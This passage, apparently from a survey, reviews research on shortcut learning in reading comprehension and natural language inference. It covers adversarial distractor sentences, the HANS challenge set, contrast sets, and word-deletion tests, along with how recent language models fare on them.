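A model can have both weaknesses. Zhou, Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization*, use the example of a question about the largest city in America in the 1790s. A model may still answer "New York" when the question asks about Canada instead, but change its answer to "Philadelphia" when "1790s" is reworded as "nineties of the 18th century". They point out that remedies tended to address only one of these problems.

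The errors under AddSent look like the result of word matching. When a model got a question wrong that it had answered correctly before the sentence was added, its new answer came from that sentence in 96.6% of cases, compared with 27.3% for people. Two other patterns would also appear if models compared amounts of word overlap. Models did better when the original passage repeated the question's wording. For BiDAF, 41.5% of the questions it still got right shared a run of four words with the original passage, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong. Models also did better on short questions, probably because changing one word of a short question leaves the added sentence with little in common with it.

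AddAny is weaker evidence. A variant that drew only on common words, not on the question's words, still brought the four models down to 46.1%, so some of the damage did not come from matching the question. AddAny also searches through thousands of strings for the most harmful one, which can show that such strings exist, but not that the model normally relies on whatever they exploit.

### Retraining on distractor sentences

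Adding distractor sentences to the training data gives a model examples where word matching fails, which are rare in SQuAD. When Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF on the original data plus sentences from the first three steps of AddSent, its F1 under AddSent rose from 34.8% to 70.4%. They then moved the distractor sentence to the start of the passage and used a different set of false answers. The retrained model scored 39.2% on this test, compared with 34.3% for a model without the extra training. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the original false answers, such as "Jeff Dean".

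Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, used a stronger model to test the effects of the distractor sentence's position and its false answers separately. After training with the distractor always at the end of the passage, the model scored 79.6% when the distractor was at the end and 52.0% when it was at the start. Training with the distractor at the start reversed the pattern, giving 79.8% at the start and 60.2% at the end. The false answers mattered less: with distractor positions varied in training, using a fixed set of false answers lowered the score by about three points when the test used a different set.

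When Wang and Bansal varied both the position and the false answers, the model scored between 76% and 78% on all four versions of the test, with almost no loss on ordinary SQuAD. This is a real improvement, but the test sentences came from much the same rewriting rules as the training sentences, so the model could have learned to recognize sentences made by those rules. A fair test of this would need distractor sentences from another source.

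Larger and later models were still vulnerable to the original test. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that pre-trained models with up to 405 billion parameters did substantially worse on adversarial question answering, including Jia and Liang's test, than on ordinary SQuAD.

 

Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026), in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, fine-tuned ELECTRA, a model of about BERT's size, on SQuAD. It answered 85.5% of the ordinary questions exactly right, and 68.9% under AddSent. They report that retraining on distractor sentences raised these scores to 90.7% and 89.9%, nearly closing the gap. But the retraining used 10,570 ordinary SQuAD examples, the same number as in the development set they tested on. If these are the same questions, the high scores partly reflect memorization.

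### Position bias

Retrained BiDAF had learned where not to look for an answer, but a model can also learn to look in a particular place, which is called position bias. About a third of SQuAD's training questions have their answer in the first sentence of the passage. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Look at the First Sentence*, trained BERT on those questions only. It then scored 85.8% F1 on test questions with answers in the first sentence and 12.1% on the rest. Training on an equally large random sample gave 85.1% over the whole test set, so a shortage of examples did not cause the low score. Shuffling the sentences of the training passages recovered most of the lost F1.

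This experiment shows only what BERT can learn from extreme data. After training on the full SQuAD dataset, BERT scored 88.7% on questions answered in the first sentence and 88.6% on the others, so it did not come to depend on answers being near the start, even though SQuAD answers do cluster there.

For current language models, the usual test moves the relevant document within a long prompt. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, placed the one document with the answer at five positions among 20. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 2.1 points for GPT-5.2. Neither model was in a long-form reasoning mode. With 500 questions per language, a two-point gap could easily be due to chance.

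Reasoning before answering also helped on multiple-choice questions, where Li and colleagues put the right option under the same letter throughout. When they told Qwen3-235B to think step by step, the gap between letters fell from 12.1 to 2.7 points. They conclude that models trained to reason at length have almost no position bias. Shorter step-by-step reasoning was less reliable outside English, and GPT-5.2 still had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese.

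### Distractor paragraphs for two-step questions

Many HotpotQA questions do not need both of their intended steps, as the success of one-paragraph models shows. *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts* (Jiang and Bansal, 2019) tested whether a model that reads all the paragraphs also skips a step. One question asks what the father of the goalkeeper Kasper Schmeichel was voted by the football body IFFHS in 1992. The intended first step is to find out that the father is Peter Schmeichel. But only one paragraph mentions such a vote, so a model can find the answer, "World's Best Goalkeeper", by matching the words "voted", "IFFHS" and "1992". Jiang and Bansal found such a shortcut in 26 of 50 sampled questions in which one paragraph leads to the other.

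To block the shortcut, they copied the paragraph containing the answer, changed the answer to "World's Best Defender" and replaced the father's name with an unrelated title. The question's last clue now fits both paragraphs, so a model can tell which is about the right man only by first identifying the father. They also added a genuine paragraph with the borrowed title so that a model trained on the new data could not spot the fakes by looking for titles that appear nowhere else.

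Adding distracting paragraphs lowered a strong model's exact-match score from 42.3% to 26.7%, and in 96.3% of its new errors the predicted answer overlapped an added paragraph. When the same model also had to mark the sentences that supported its answer, its score fell only from 43.1% to 34.0%. A second model, which Jiang and Bansal designed to work in two steps, scored lower on the altered questions with this extra task (32.3%) than without it (34.7%). After training on altered questions, both models did better with the task than without it.

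Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024), in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, ran this test on two Llama 2 models and Mixtral. They prompted the models without fine-tuning them on HotpotQA, and none lost any F1. They then had GPT-4 write more carefully designed distractors, in pairs of paragraphs that form a complete but false chain of reasoning. For example, one question asks for the capacity of the arena where a hockey team played its home games. The new paragraphs describe the arena where the team played its *playoff* games and give its capacity.

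The F1 of GPT-3.5 fell from 77.2% to 52.7%, and GPT-4 lost 14 points when the researchers used four such paragraphs. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not remove the effect. The new paragraphs replaced old distractors, so the prompts had no more paragraphs than before, and people in a small study had no trouble finding the right answers. The unchanged scores on the 2019 test therefore showed only that these models did not rely on the crude word matching that the test was built to detect. The models could still overlook the difference between a home game and a playoff game.

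### Misleading text and current models

Distracting text can still badly mislead models that reason at length before answering. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added either a random document or a misleading text to prompts from eleven benchmarks, including MuSiQue, a set of multi-step reading questions. A language model wrote the misleading texts to suit each question. All three models below write out their reasoning before answering.

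| Model | MuSiQue, nothing added | Random document | Misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3% | 85.0% | 37.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0% | 69.0% | 67.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0% | 74.0% | 64.3% |

Gemini's score barely changed with the random document but fell 50 points with the misleading text. DeepSeek-R1's score fell by nearly the same amount with each, so most of its loss may have little to do with the added text's resemblance to the question.

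Lee and colleagues also found that the more a distractor resembled the question, the longer the models reasoned and the less often they were right. They took this as a sign that extra reasoning lowers accuracy. But a confusing prompt could cause both the long reasoning and the errors, so the correlation does not show that shorter reasoning would have helped. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) gives their interpretation some support. It found that vision-language models tuned to reason mention irrelevant objects more often than the models they were built from, especially in wrong answers.

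Lee and colleagues tried to remove the weakness from three smaller models through training. Fine-tuning on prompts with distractors usually lowered scores. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, worked better. On average, it worked best when it rewarded the model for quoting the useful source as well as for answering correctly. On MuSiQue with misleading text, however, two of the three models did slightly worse with both rewards than with the reward for correct answers alone.

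Real documents on the same topic do much less harm. In *MUDDLE*, Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) surrounded a source document with two or four others that people and a language model had checked for stray answers. As a control, they used documents of similar length on other topics.

| Model | Source alone | Four on the same topic | Four on other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 76.3% | 70.7% | 74.8% |
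| gemini-3.5-flash | 73.3% | 72.6% | 71.1% |
| grok-4.3 | 74.4% | 68.2% | 70.7% |

Luo and colleagues report a statistically significant effect of topic only for gpt-5-mini, of about four points. The difference between this and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 50-point loss is probably due more to the added text than to the newer models. A report on a related subject rarely contains a competing answer to the exact question, but a text written to mislead can. If such a text states a false answer outright, a model that repeats it may be relying on a bad source, which is a different failure from matching words.

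### A shortcut or ordinary difficulty

Added text can also hurt a model when it is unrelated to the question and suggests no wrong answer. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied five open models with up to about eight billion parameters. In their main example, a model has to complete "The capital of Germany is". Putting "Computers are useful" in front lowers the model's raw score for "Berlin" by 1.1, and a longer sentence about computers lowers it by 2.3, though neither sentence names another city. A false statement that the capital is Munich lowers the score only slightly more, by 2.6.

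Kukreja and colleagues traced part of the interference to a small set of attention heads, the components that carry information from one word's position to another. Blocking about ten of these heads from attending to the added text recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average, and the models could mostly still use helpful text. The interference looks more like information leaking between unrelated parts of the prompt than a rule for choosing answers.

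Similar effects appear in longer reasoning. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) added irrelevant facts to mathematical word problems. Errors increased with the number of added facts, and increased faster in problems that needed more steps. The models chose wrong steps and also made more arithmetic mistakes, which word matching cannot explain. *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026) reports that extra documents lower accuracy even when the prompt contains all the necessary evidence, and suggests that these documents divert the reasoning at an early step.

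A fall in accuracy is therefore not enough to establish a shortcut. An experimenter also needs to know how much accuracy the model loses when the added text is equally long but unrelated, and whether its wrong answers come from the distractor. Even then, some of the loss may come from the difficulty of telling similar sentences apart, which affects careful readers too. People lost 3.4 points on AddOneSent, so this difficulty can account for only a small part of the 29 points that the 2017 models lost.

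## Test sets on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer

A distractor sentence makes word matching fail in reading comprehension. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a challenge set that does the same for natural language inference. In half of its 30,000 sentence pairs, a rule based on the words the two sentences share gives the wrong answer.

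### Three rules about shared words

A model that follows the lexical overlap rule answers "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. The subsequence rule is narrower, because the hypothesis must be an unbroken run of words from the premise. Under the constituent rule, that run must also be a complete grammatical unit, such as a clause. Each rule works for some sentences and fails for others:

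| Rule | Entailed | Not entailed |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | "The lawyer was advised by the actor" / "The actor advised the lawyer" | "The doctors visited the lawyer" / "The lawyer visited the doctors" |
| Subsequence | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" / "Tourists helped the lawyer" | "The senator near the lawyer danced" / "The lawyer danced" |
| Constituent | "The lawyer knew that the judges shouted" / "The judges shouted" | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" / "The actor slept" |

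A program generated 1,000 pairs from each of 30 templates. For each rule, there are five templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. One subsequence template has the premise "The N1 P the N2 V" and the hypothesis "The N2 V", where N is a noun, P a preposition and V a verb. One pair it produces is "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". Nearly any combination of the words in the vocabulary is plausible, so a model cannot reject a hypothesis just because it describes something unlikely.

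McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI and counted "neutral" and "contradiction" as non-entailment. BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI's test set. On HANS, it labeled 95 to 99% of the entailed items correctly, depending on the rule. On the non-entailed items, it got 16% right for lexical overlap, 4% for subsequences and 16% for constituents. None of the other three models got more than 11% right on any non-entailed group.

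BERT's six HANS scores average about 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but an overall score doesn't show how the errors are distributed. Guessing would produce errors equally often on both labels, whereas nearly all of BERT's errors were on examples where the shared words were misleading.

### A hundred training runs

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the small classifier on top of BERT. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI's development set. On the lexical overlap items in HANS where the premise does not entail the hypothesis, they scored from 5% to 55%. On the items that only swap subject and object, they scored from 0% to 66%.

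Runs with the same MultiNLI score had therefore learned different rules. The score can barely reflect the difference, because in only 261 of MultiNLI's 392,702 training pairs does the hypothesis use only words from the premise without being entailed by it. At that rate, the development set would contain about seven such pairs among 9,815, and a model that got them all wrong would lose less than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy.

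The best run's 55% on the non-entailed overlap items was not the result of guessing, because every run labeled at least 93% of the entailed ones correctly. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis by Juneja and colleagues, who found that the runs fall into two groups in separate regions of parameter space. One group makes some use of syntax, and the other treats a sentence much like an unordered collection of words.

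Even the better runs had not learned a general rule about who did what to whom. When the premise was passive ("The senators were helped by the managers") and the hypothesis reversed the roles, no run got more than 4% right. A HANS score averages over such constructions and comes from a single run. With another ordering of the training data, the first BERT model's 16% on lexical overlap might have been 5% or 55%. Its failures on the other two rules are more consistent across runs, since no run exceeded 14% on non-entailed subsequences or 24% on non-entailed constituents.

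### Unusual sentences and missing data

Critics can object that HANS tests sentences that hardly occur in the training data, so failure on it may show only that the data was missing. People rarely write sentences like "The judge by the actor stopped the banker". Even the 261 counterexamples to the overlap rule in MultiNLI are weak evidence against it, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise that the hypothesis lacks, and a model could handle those with a separate rule about negation. People also find HANS harder than MultiNLI. Crowd workers got 76% right on HANS, compared with the 92% that Nangia and Bowman had found on MultiNLI, though three linguists got 97% on HANS.

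Unfamiliarity alone, however, would not make the errors so one-sided. The entailed items use the same vocabulary and are often just as odd, yet the models got nearly all of them right. Crowd workers were about equally accurate on entailed items (75%) and the others (77%). McCoy and colleagues also limited this problem when they built HANS. Where an item depends on how a particular verb behaves, they used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in each relevant construction in MultiNLI's training data. BERT could probably also distinguish subjects from objects, since Goldberg had found that it was good at matching verbs to their subjects.

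Retraining results also support the objection. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates to the training data, BERT's accuracy rose to about 100% on all six groups of items. The low scores therefore did not show that BERT was incapable of the task.

To check whether BERT had only memorized the templates, they repeated the retraining with some templates withheld. BERT then got 100% on subject-object swaps that it had not trained on, but 0% on withheld passives. If the added data included only entailed passives, BERT labeled every non-entailed passive wrongly. If it included only non-entailed passives, BERT labeled every entailed one wrongly. It had apparently learned a new shortcut, associating passive premises with a particular label. The retraining also helped on a separate set of comparisons by Dasgupta and colleagues, where the question is whether one animal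 being nastier than another entails the reverse. BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed items rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

MultiNLI contained too few counterexamples to rule out the overlap rule, and most runs learned something close to it. Missing data and a shortcut are therefore compatible explanations.

### Balancing the cue words

The missing-data objection is weaker when the test uses ordinary sentences and only the cue's relation to the answer changes. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, made such a test from a dataset of short arguments. Each item gives a claim and a reason, and the model must choose which of two warrants, or linking assumptions, makes the reason support the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people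 can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that all other search engines do.

The best of 20 BERT runs scored 77%, close to the 80% average of people without training in the task. The median run scored 71%. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the dataset, had concluded that nobody could solve the task just by looking at the words, partly because a simple language model that compared the probabilities of the two warrants did no better than chance on the test set.

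Niven and Kao found that the word "not" was a cue to the correct warrant. In 64% of items, only one of the two warrants contains it, and that warrant is correct in 61% of those items. BERT reached 71% in its best run when it saw only the warrants. Niven and Kao attribute the six-point gap between this and BERT's best score on the full input to further cues, because adding the reason to the warrants raised the best score by four points and adding the claim raised it by two. This calculation is shaky because it compares best runs. On average, BERT did worse with the reason or the claim added than with the warrants alone.

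Their balanced test set is much stronger evidence. For each item, they added a copy with the claim negated, which makes the other warrant correct. For example, when the claim becomes "Google is a harmful monopoly", the correct warrant is that all other search engines redirect to Google. Each warrant is correct once and incorrect once, so a model that uses only the warrants must score 50%. BERT, trained on the original data, averaged 50% and never exceeded 53%.

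Niven and Kao conclude that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". That is fair for these runs, which had only 1,210 original training items, but the results do not show what BERT could learn from a larger dataset without the cues.

### Small edits to real test items

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) extended this approach to ten datasets. A contrast set is a small group of items that experts make by editing one real test item, usually so that the right answer changes. The edits are small enough to leave most of the original's artifacts in place. One passage describes Tom as a dissolute alcoholic, which makes "every other night" a likely answer to how often he drinks. In the edited passage, he keeps very healthy habits. The experts wrote their edits without consulting a model's answers, so the sets do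 not target one model's weaknesses.

A model is consistent on a contrast set if it gets the original and every edited version right. These are the results for four of the reading comprehension datasets:

| Dataset | Original test | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 79.9% | 54.2% | 39.0% |
| Quoref | 70.5% | 55.4% | 29.9% |
| ROPES | 47.7% | 32.5% | 17.6% |
| BoolQ | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |

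The first two columns of scores use F1 for DROP and Quoref, exact match for ROPES and accuracy for BoolQ. Consistency is not comparable across datasets, because a BoolQ set has about five edited items and a ROPES set has one. On ROPES, if success on the original and edited versions were independent, the model would get both right about 15.5% of the time (0.477 × 0.325). The actual figure was only slightly higher, so a correct answer on the original was a weak predictor of whether the model could handle a small change to it.

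Some of the losses reflect ordinary difficulty. On Quoref, people lost 6.8 points on the edited items, almost half of the model's 15.1-point loss, although Gardner and colleagues describe human performance as comparable on the original and edited items. DROP, which tests reasoning about numbers and events, gives a clearer sign of a shortcut. Its questions about which event came first usually follow the order of the passage. The model's F1 was 47.3% on items where the experts had changed the order of events, and 67.5% on items where they had added an extra reasoning step. If difficulty were the main problem, F1 should have been lower on the items with the extra step.

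Gardner and colleagues note that a contrast set can reveal a failure but cannot confirm that a model has learned the task, because no one can write every possible edit. A fall in accuracy also does not identify the cue responsible. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) try to identify the cue by editing it while keeping the answer the same. One language model proposes surface patterns that may predict a label in MultiNLI. Another then rewrites items to remove a pattern without changing the relation between the sentences. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls, the classifier was probably using the pattern.

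This test confirmed nine of ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa, including cues based on word overlap. RoBERTa did not rely on the cues for contradiction that BERT used, although both were trained on MultiNLI. The test's main weakness is that an edit often removes several patterns at once, so part of the effect credited to one pattern may come from another.

### Language models and step-by-step answers

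Large language models usually work from a prompt without fine-tuning on MultiNLI, but they can still follow similar rules. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested eight models on a collection they call Shortcut Suite. Three of its six parts use HANS items, one for each rule. The other three alter MultiNLI items:

- Negation adds a true but irrelevant phrase, such as "and green is not red", to the hypothesis.
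- Position adds five repetitions of a phrase such as "red is red" at the start or end of a sentence.
- Style rewrites the premise in the English of the Bible.

GPT-4 scored 85.6% on ordinary items but 54.3% with the added negation, and it predicted contradiction more often, as it would if it treated "not" as a cue. But its score also fell to 67.4% with the repeated phrases, so some of the loss under negation may come from the strangeness of the added text. The position and style sets are weak tests of shortcuts because Yuan and colleagues do not show that a phrase's position or biblical English predicts any label in ordinary data. A model may do badly on these sets simply because the text is hard to understand.

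They also compared direct answers with answers that followed a written step-by-step analysis, and concluded that the analysis notably reduces reliance on shortcuts. Their results on two of the HANS rules are more mixed:

| Model and rule | Direct, entailed | Direct, not entailed | Step by step, entailed | Step by step, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, subsequence | 95.8% | 73.5% | 98.0% | 61.3% |
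| GPT-4, constituent | 96.7% | 80.0% | 96.0% | 94.0% |
| Gemini-Pro, subsequence | 88.6% | 48.6% | 65.9% | 56.3% |
| Gemini-Pro, constituent | 77.9% | 47.2% | 74.9% | 58.9% |
| Llama 2 13B, subsequence | 99.7% | 6.0% | 52.5% | 56.8% |
| Llama 2 13B, constituent | 95.9% | 0.8% | 53.9% | 41.7% |

Writing out the steps gained Llama 41 points on non-entailed constituents, which Yuan and colleagues cite as a success, but lost it 42 points on entailed ones, so its average stayed at about 48%. Llama no longer answered "entailment" nearly every time, but it was no better at telling entailed items from non-entailed ones. GPT-4 improved on constituents, but on subsequences it followed the shortcut more, answering "entailment" more often whether or not that was right.

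The written analyses contained three kinds of error. In the first, which Yuan and colleagues call distraction, the model attends to irrelevant text. When the input included five repetitions of "red is red" and the words "Look, there's a legend here", one model described the premise as nothing but repetitions and answered "neutral". In disguised comprehension, the model misreads a word or a sentence's structure and substitutes one concept for another. In a logical fallacy, it oversimplifies the reasoning, for example by drawing a broad conclusion from one instance.

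Some of the models' written analyses read like statements of the shortcut. Gemini-Pro was given the premise that the manager near the professor recommended the bankers, and the hypothesis that the professor recommended them. It wrote that the hypothesis "simply restates the same idea". This is clearly wrong, but the analysis may not reflect how the model chose its answer.

Yuan and colleagues also checked the analyses for internal contradictions, using a separate NLI model to compare each step with the others. For most models, it flagged more than half of the analyses. The measure looks unreliable, however. On non-entailed overlap items, GPT-4's step-by-step answers were all correct, but only 11.3% of its analyses passed. A correct analysis of such an item has to restate two conflicting sentences, which the NLI model may have flagged as a contradiction.

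### Later scores on HANS

Including examples in the prompt greatly improves performance on HANS. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that a model with 530 billion parameters scored at chance without examples and improved sharply with them. In *Lost in Inference* (2024), Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues found the same pattern on HANS and three other inference datasets, using Llama 3.1 and Mistral models with no training beyond pre-training. Even one example helped considerably, and larger models did better. Test items copied into the pre-training data are unlikely to explain these results, because Madaan and colleagues found almost no HANS text in the data they checked.

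A handful of examples cannot teach a model English syntax, so these models must already have had much of the knowledge that HANS requires. The examples may have made the task clearer or corrected a bias toward one label. This supports part of the missing-data objection, since a low score without examples is weak evidence that a model can't do the task.

Small models can do badly on HANS even with examples in the prompt. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3 1B scored 52.3% in this setting. Amplifying some of the attention heads it uses to link distant parts of a sentence raised the score to 54.9%. Without separate scores for entailed and non-entailed items, it is unclear whether the model scored 52.3% by following the overlap rule or by guessing.

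Newer models also make many errors on Adversarial NLI, a dataset of items that people wrote to make models fail. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis report scores of 71.4% for GPT-4o and 57.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Because the items do not isolate a single shortcut, the errors do not show which one, if any, the models used.

### Hypotheses the model already accepts

A language model can also ignore the premise because it has already learned that the hypothesis is true. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) first asked LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B whether each hypothesis was true, false or unknown, without any premise. They then paired the hypotheses with premises that kept the same names but used a random verb phrase. For example, "George Bush resided in Texas" does not entail "George Bush is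 a politician from Texas". The models wrongly answered "entailment" 1.9 to 2.2 times as often when they had already called the hypothesis true. In a manual check, 9.6% of the random premises did entail the hypothesis, which is probably too few to explain a doubling.

This preference distorts scores on ordinary items. McKenna and colleagues split a set of real inference questions by whether the preference pointed to the right answer, and scored models on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 where the preference helped and 10.8 where it misled. Replacing names with labels such as "location X" narrowed the gap from 74 points to 48, which suggests that the names helped the model retrieve memorized information. Instructing the models to ignore memorized information had little effect.

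LLaMA and PaLM were only pre-trained, so the preference must have come from pre-training. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) contrasts this preference with hypothesis-only cues, which have a similar effect but come from artifacts in the training dataset. Removing the artifacts from an inference dataset would therefore leave this shortcut in place.

The strongest recent models seem much less prone to judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, at least in formal arguments. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms, two-premise arguments in which the validity of the conclusion can conflict with its believability. Six models judged validity correctly more than 95% of the time. Llama 3.2 1B got 51.9%, and its answers matched believability more often than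 validity. However, syllogisms come in a small number of standard forms, and a model that has learned them may still rely on memory when judging an ordinary passage.

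## Tests that delete words or use newly written items

Researchers can also delete so many words from a test item that a reader could no longer work out the answer. If a model still gives the right label, it must be relying on something other than the meaning of the full sentences. In *NLI Data Sanity Check* (2021), Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues deleted every noun from MultiNLI's development set. BERT, fine-tuned on the intact training data, still labeled 69.8% of the pairs correctly, down from 83.7%. For example, it correctly labeled the pair "In the other, the beat the" and "The are a better" as neutral.

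Some pairs still make some sense without their nouns. BERT also found the contradiction between "To be sure, not all are" and "Every single is a", and a reader can too, because "not all" conflicts with "every single" whatever the missing nouns were. Accuracy after deletion therefore reflects both shortcuts and inferences that don't need the nouns.

A model might also restore some of the missing words, since BERT and RoBERTa learned to fill gaps during pre-training. Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues tested this on a set of paraphrases in *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?* (2022). RoBERTa guessed a hidden noun correctly 34.1% of the time when the rest of the sentence was intact, but 14.7% when all the other nouns were missing. Gap-filling can therefore explain only part of the 72.9% that RoBERTa scored on MultiNLI without nouns, down from 87.9% with the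 nouns included.

### Shuffled words

Reordering the words has a similarly small effect. Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, sorted the words of each MultiNLI hypothesis alphabetically. RoBERTa kept its original prediction for 79% of the items, with an average confidence of about 95%. Crowd workers judged 94% of a sample of sorted texts to be meaningless.

In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) shuffled the words in both sentences of each pair 100 times. On MultiNLI items that RoBERTa had originally labeled correctly, it gave the right label to 71% of the shuffles. The researchers emphasize a less informative figure, that for 98.7% of items at least one shuffle led RoBERTa to the right label. A model that guessed at random on every shuffle would also achieve this for practically every item. Two experts in the task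 scored 58% and 38% on 200 shuffled pairs, but comparing them with RoBERTa is unfair to them because the researchers had chosen only shuffles that RoBERTa got right.

These models had to choose a label because their training included no option to reject a sentence. When Sinha and colleagues also trained RoBERTa to make its predictions on shuffled pairs as uncertain as possible, its accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI items stayed at about 91%. The model could evidently distinguish scrambled sentences from normal ones, but ordinary training did not reward treating them differently.

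### Memorized items or surviving cues

The web text used to train large language models may also have included MultiNLI itself. In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis repeated the deletion tests with eight language models that had not been fine-tuned on the task, and compared two explanations for high scores on text with words deleted.

If a model recognizes items it has memorized, it should answer items with deleted words more accurately when their original text appears in its pre-training data, and when they come from widely circulated benchmarks. If it relies on cues that survive the deletion, it should do better on items that a hypothesis-only classifier can solve, regardless of whether it has seen the text before. This advantage should disappear when the cue words are deleted too.

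They compared MultiNLI, which is full of known cues, with Adversarial NLI (ANLI), which has fewer. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) built ANLI in three rounds, described in *Adversarial NLI*. A writer received a short passage and a target label, and had to write a hypothesis that a trained model would mislabel. The writer saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and could try up to five times in the first round and ten in the later ones. When the model failed, two other people checked the label, and a third broke ties. After each round, Nie and colleagues trained a stronger model on the new data for the writers to try to fool in the next round.

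In one passage, a goose runs onto a rugby field while the crowd chants its name. The hypothesis is that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This follows from the passage, but the model labeled it "neutral".

A cue such as "not" does little to help a writer fool a model that already uses it, so this procedure should leave fewer cues, but some remained. A RoBERTa model trained only on hypotheses, including ANLI's, scored 49.7% on ANLI's first-round test set and 42.8% on its third-round test set, compared with 60.2% on MultiNLI.

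Each ANLI test set contains only items that fooled that round's model. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, points out that any model that makes mistakes will fail a test made up of its own mistakes, and so will similar models, regardless of their ability. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports signs that such data lowers the targeted model's scores disproportionately. Low scores on ANLI are therefore hard to interpret, particularly for RoBERTa, which was the target in the second and third rounds. Comparing each model's scores on damaged and intact versions of the same items reduces this problem.

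### Measuring what a model keeps

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis measure the share of above-chance performance that survives the damage:

R = 100 × (perturbed score − chance) / (clean score − chance).

The clean score is for intact items, and the perturbed score is for altered ones. An R of 100 means the model lost no accuracy, and an R of 0 means its accuracy fell to chance. For example, Qwen3.8-27B scored 88.9% on intact MultiNLI items, where chance is 33.3%, and its R was 63 when nouns were removed. Its accuracy without nouns was therefore about 33.3 + 0.63 × (88.9 − 33.3), or 68%.

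R is less stable when the clean score is low. RoBERTa scores about 44% on ANLI's third round, only 11 points above chance, so a one-point change in its damaged score changes R by about nine points. On MultiNLI, the same change moves R by less than two points.

Deleting words can also push a model toward a single answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of MultiNLI items when their nouns were deleted, compared with 52% when the items were intact. Such a model may still give "contradiction" a higher score on true contradictions than on other items, even though "neutral" nearly always gets the highest score. Its accuracy then understates how well it can tell the items apart.

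To correct for this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis take the model's score for each label, subtract that label's average score over all items with the same damage, and pick the label with the highest result. If "neutral" scores two units above "contradiction" on average but only one unit above it on a particular item, "contradiction" scores higher after the correction. The method doesn't use the correct answers. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues used a similar method in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), estimating GPT-3's preference for certain answers by giving it an empty input such as "N/A".

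The correction makes a large difference for some models. For example, DeepSeek's R on MultiNLI without nouns rises from 22, computed from raw accuracy, to 49 after recentring. The scores needed for the correction were not available from Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7, so their figures may be too low.

### Results on MultiNLI and ANLI

With nouns deleted, every system that answered without reasoning first kept much more of its performance on MultiNLI (36 to 72%) than on ANLI (14 to 29%). On MultiNLI, a fine-tuned RoBERTa kept the most and Mistral kept the least, but Mistral's scores are uncorrected. The lowest figure based on corrected scores was 47%. Size made little difference. Of two OLMo 3 models trained on the same data, the one with 7 billion parameters kept 68% on MultiNLI and the one with 32 billion kept 70%.

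Part of the gap may reflect differences in the datasets' content. When the researchers deleted numbers instead of nouns, the four models with downloadable weights kept at least 96% on MultiNLI but only 65 to 71% on ANLI. Nie and colleagues had found that about a quarter of ANLI items depend on numbers, mostly dates and ages. A model that used no shortcuts would also lose more on such items, so the gap alone cannot measure how many cues each dataset contains.

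Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, did not show the same gap. Its accuracy was 43% on MultiNLI and 38% on ANLI. These are raw accuracies for one model on only 400 items per task, so they do not show whether reasoning models in general behave differently.

### Looking for memorized text

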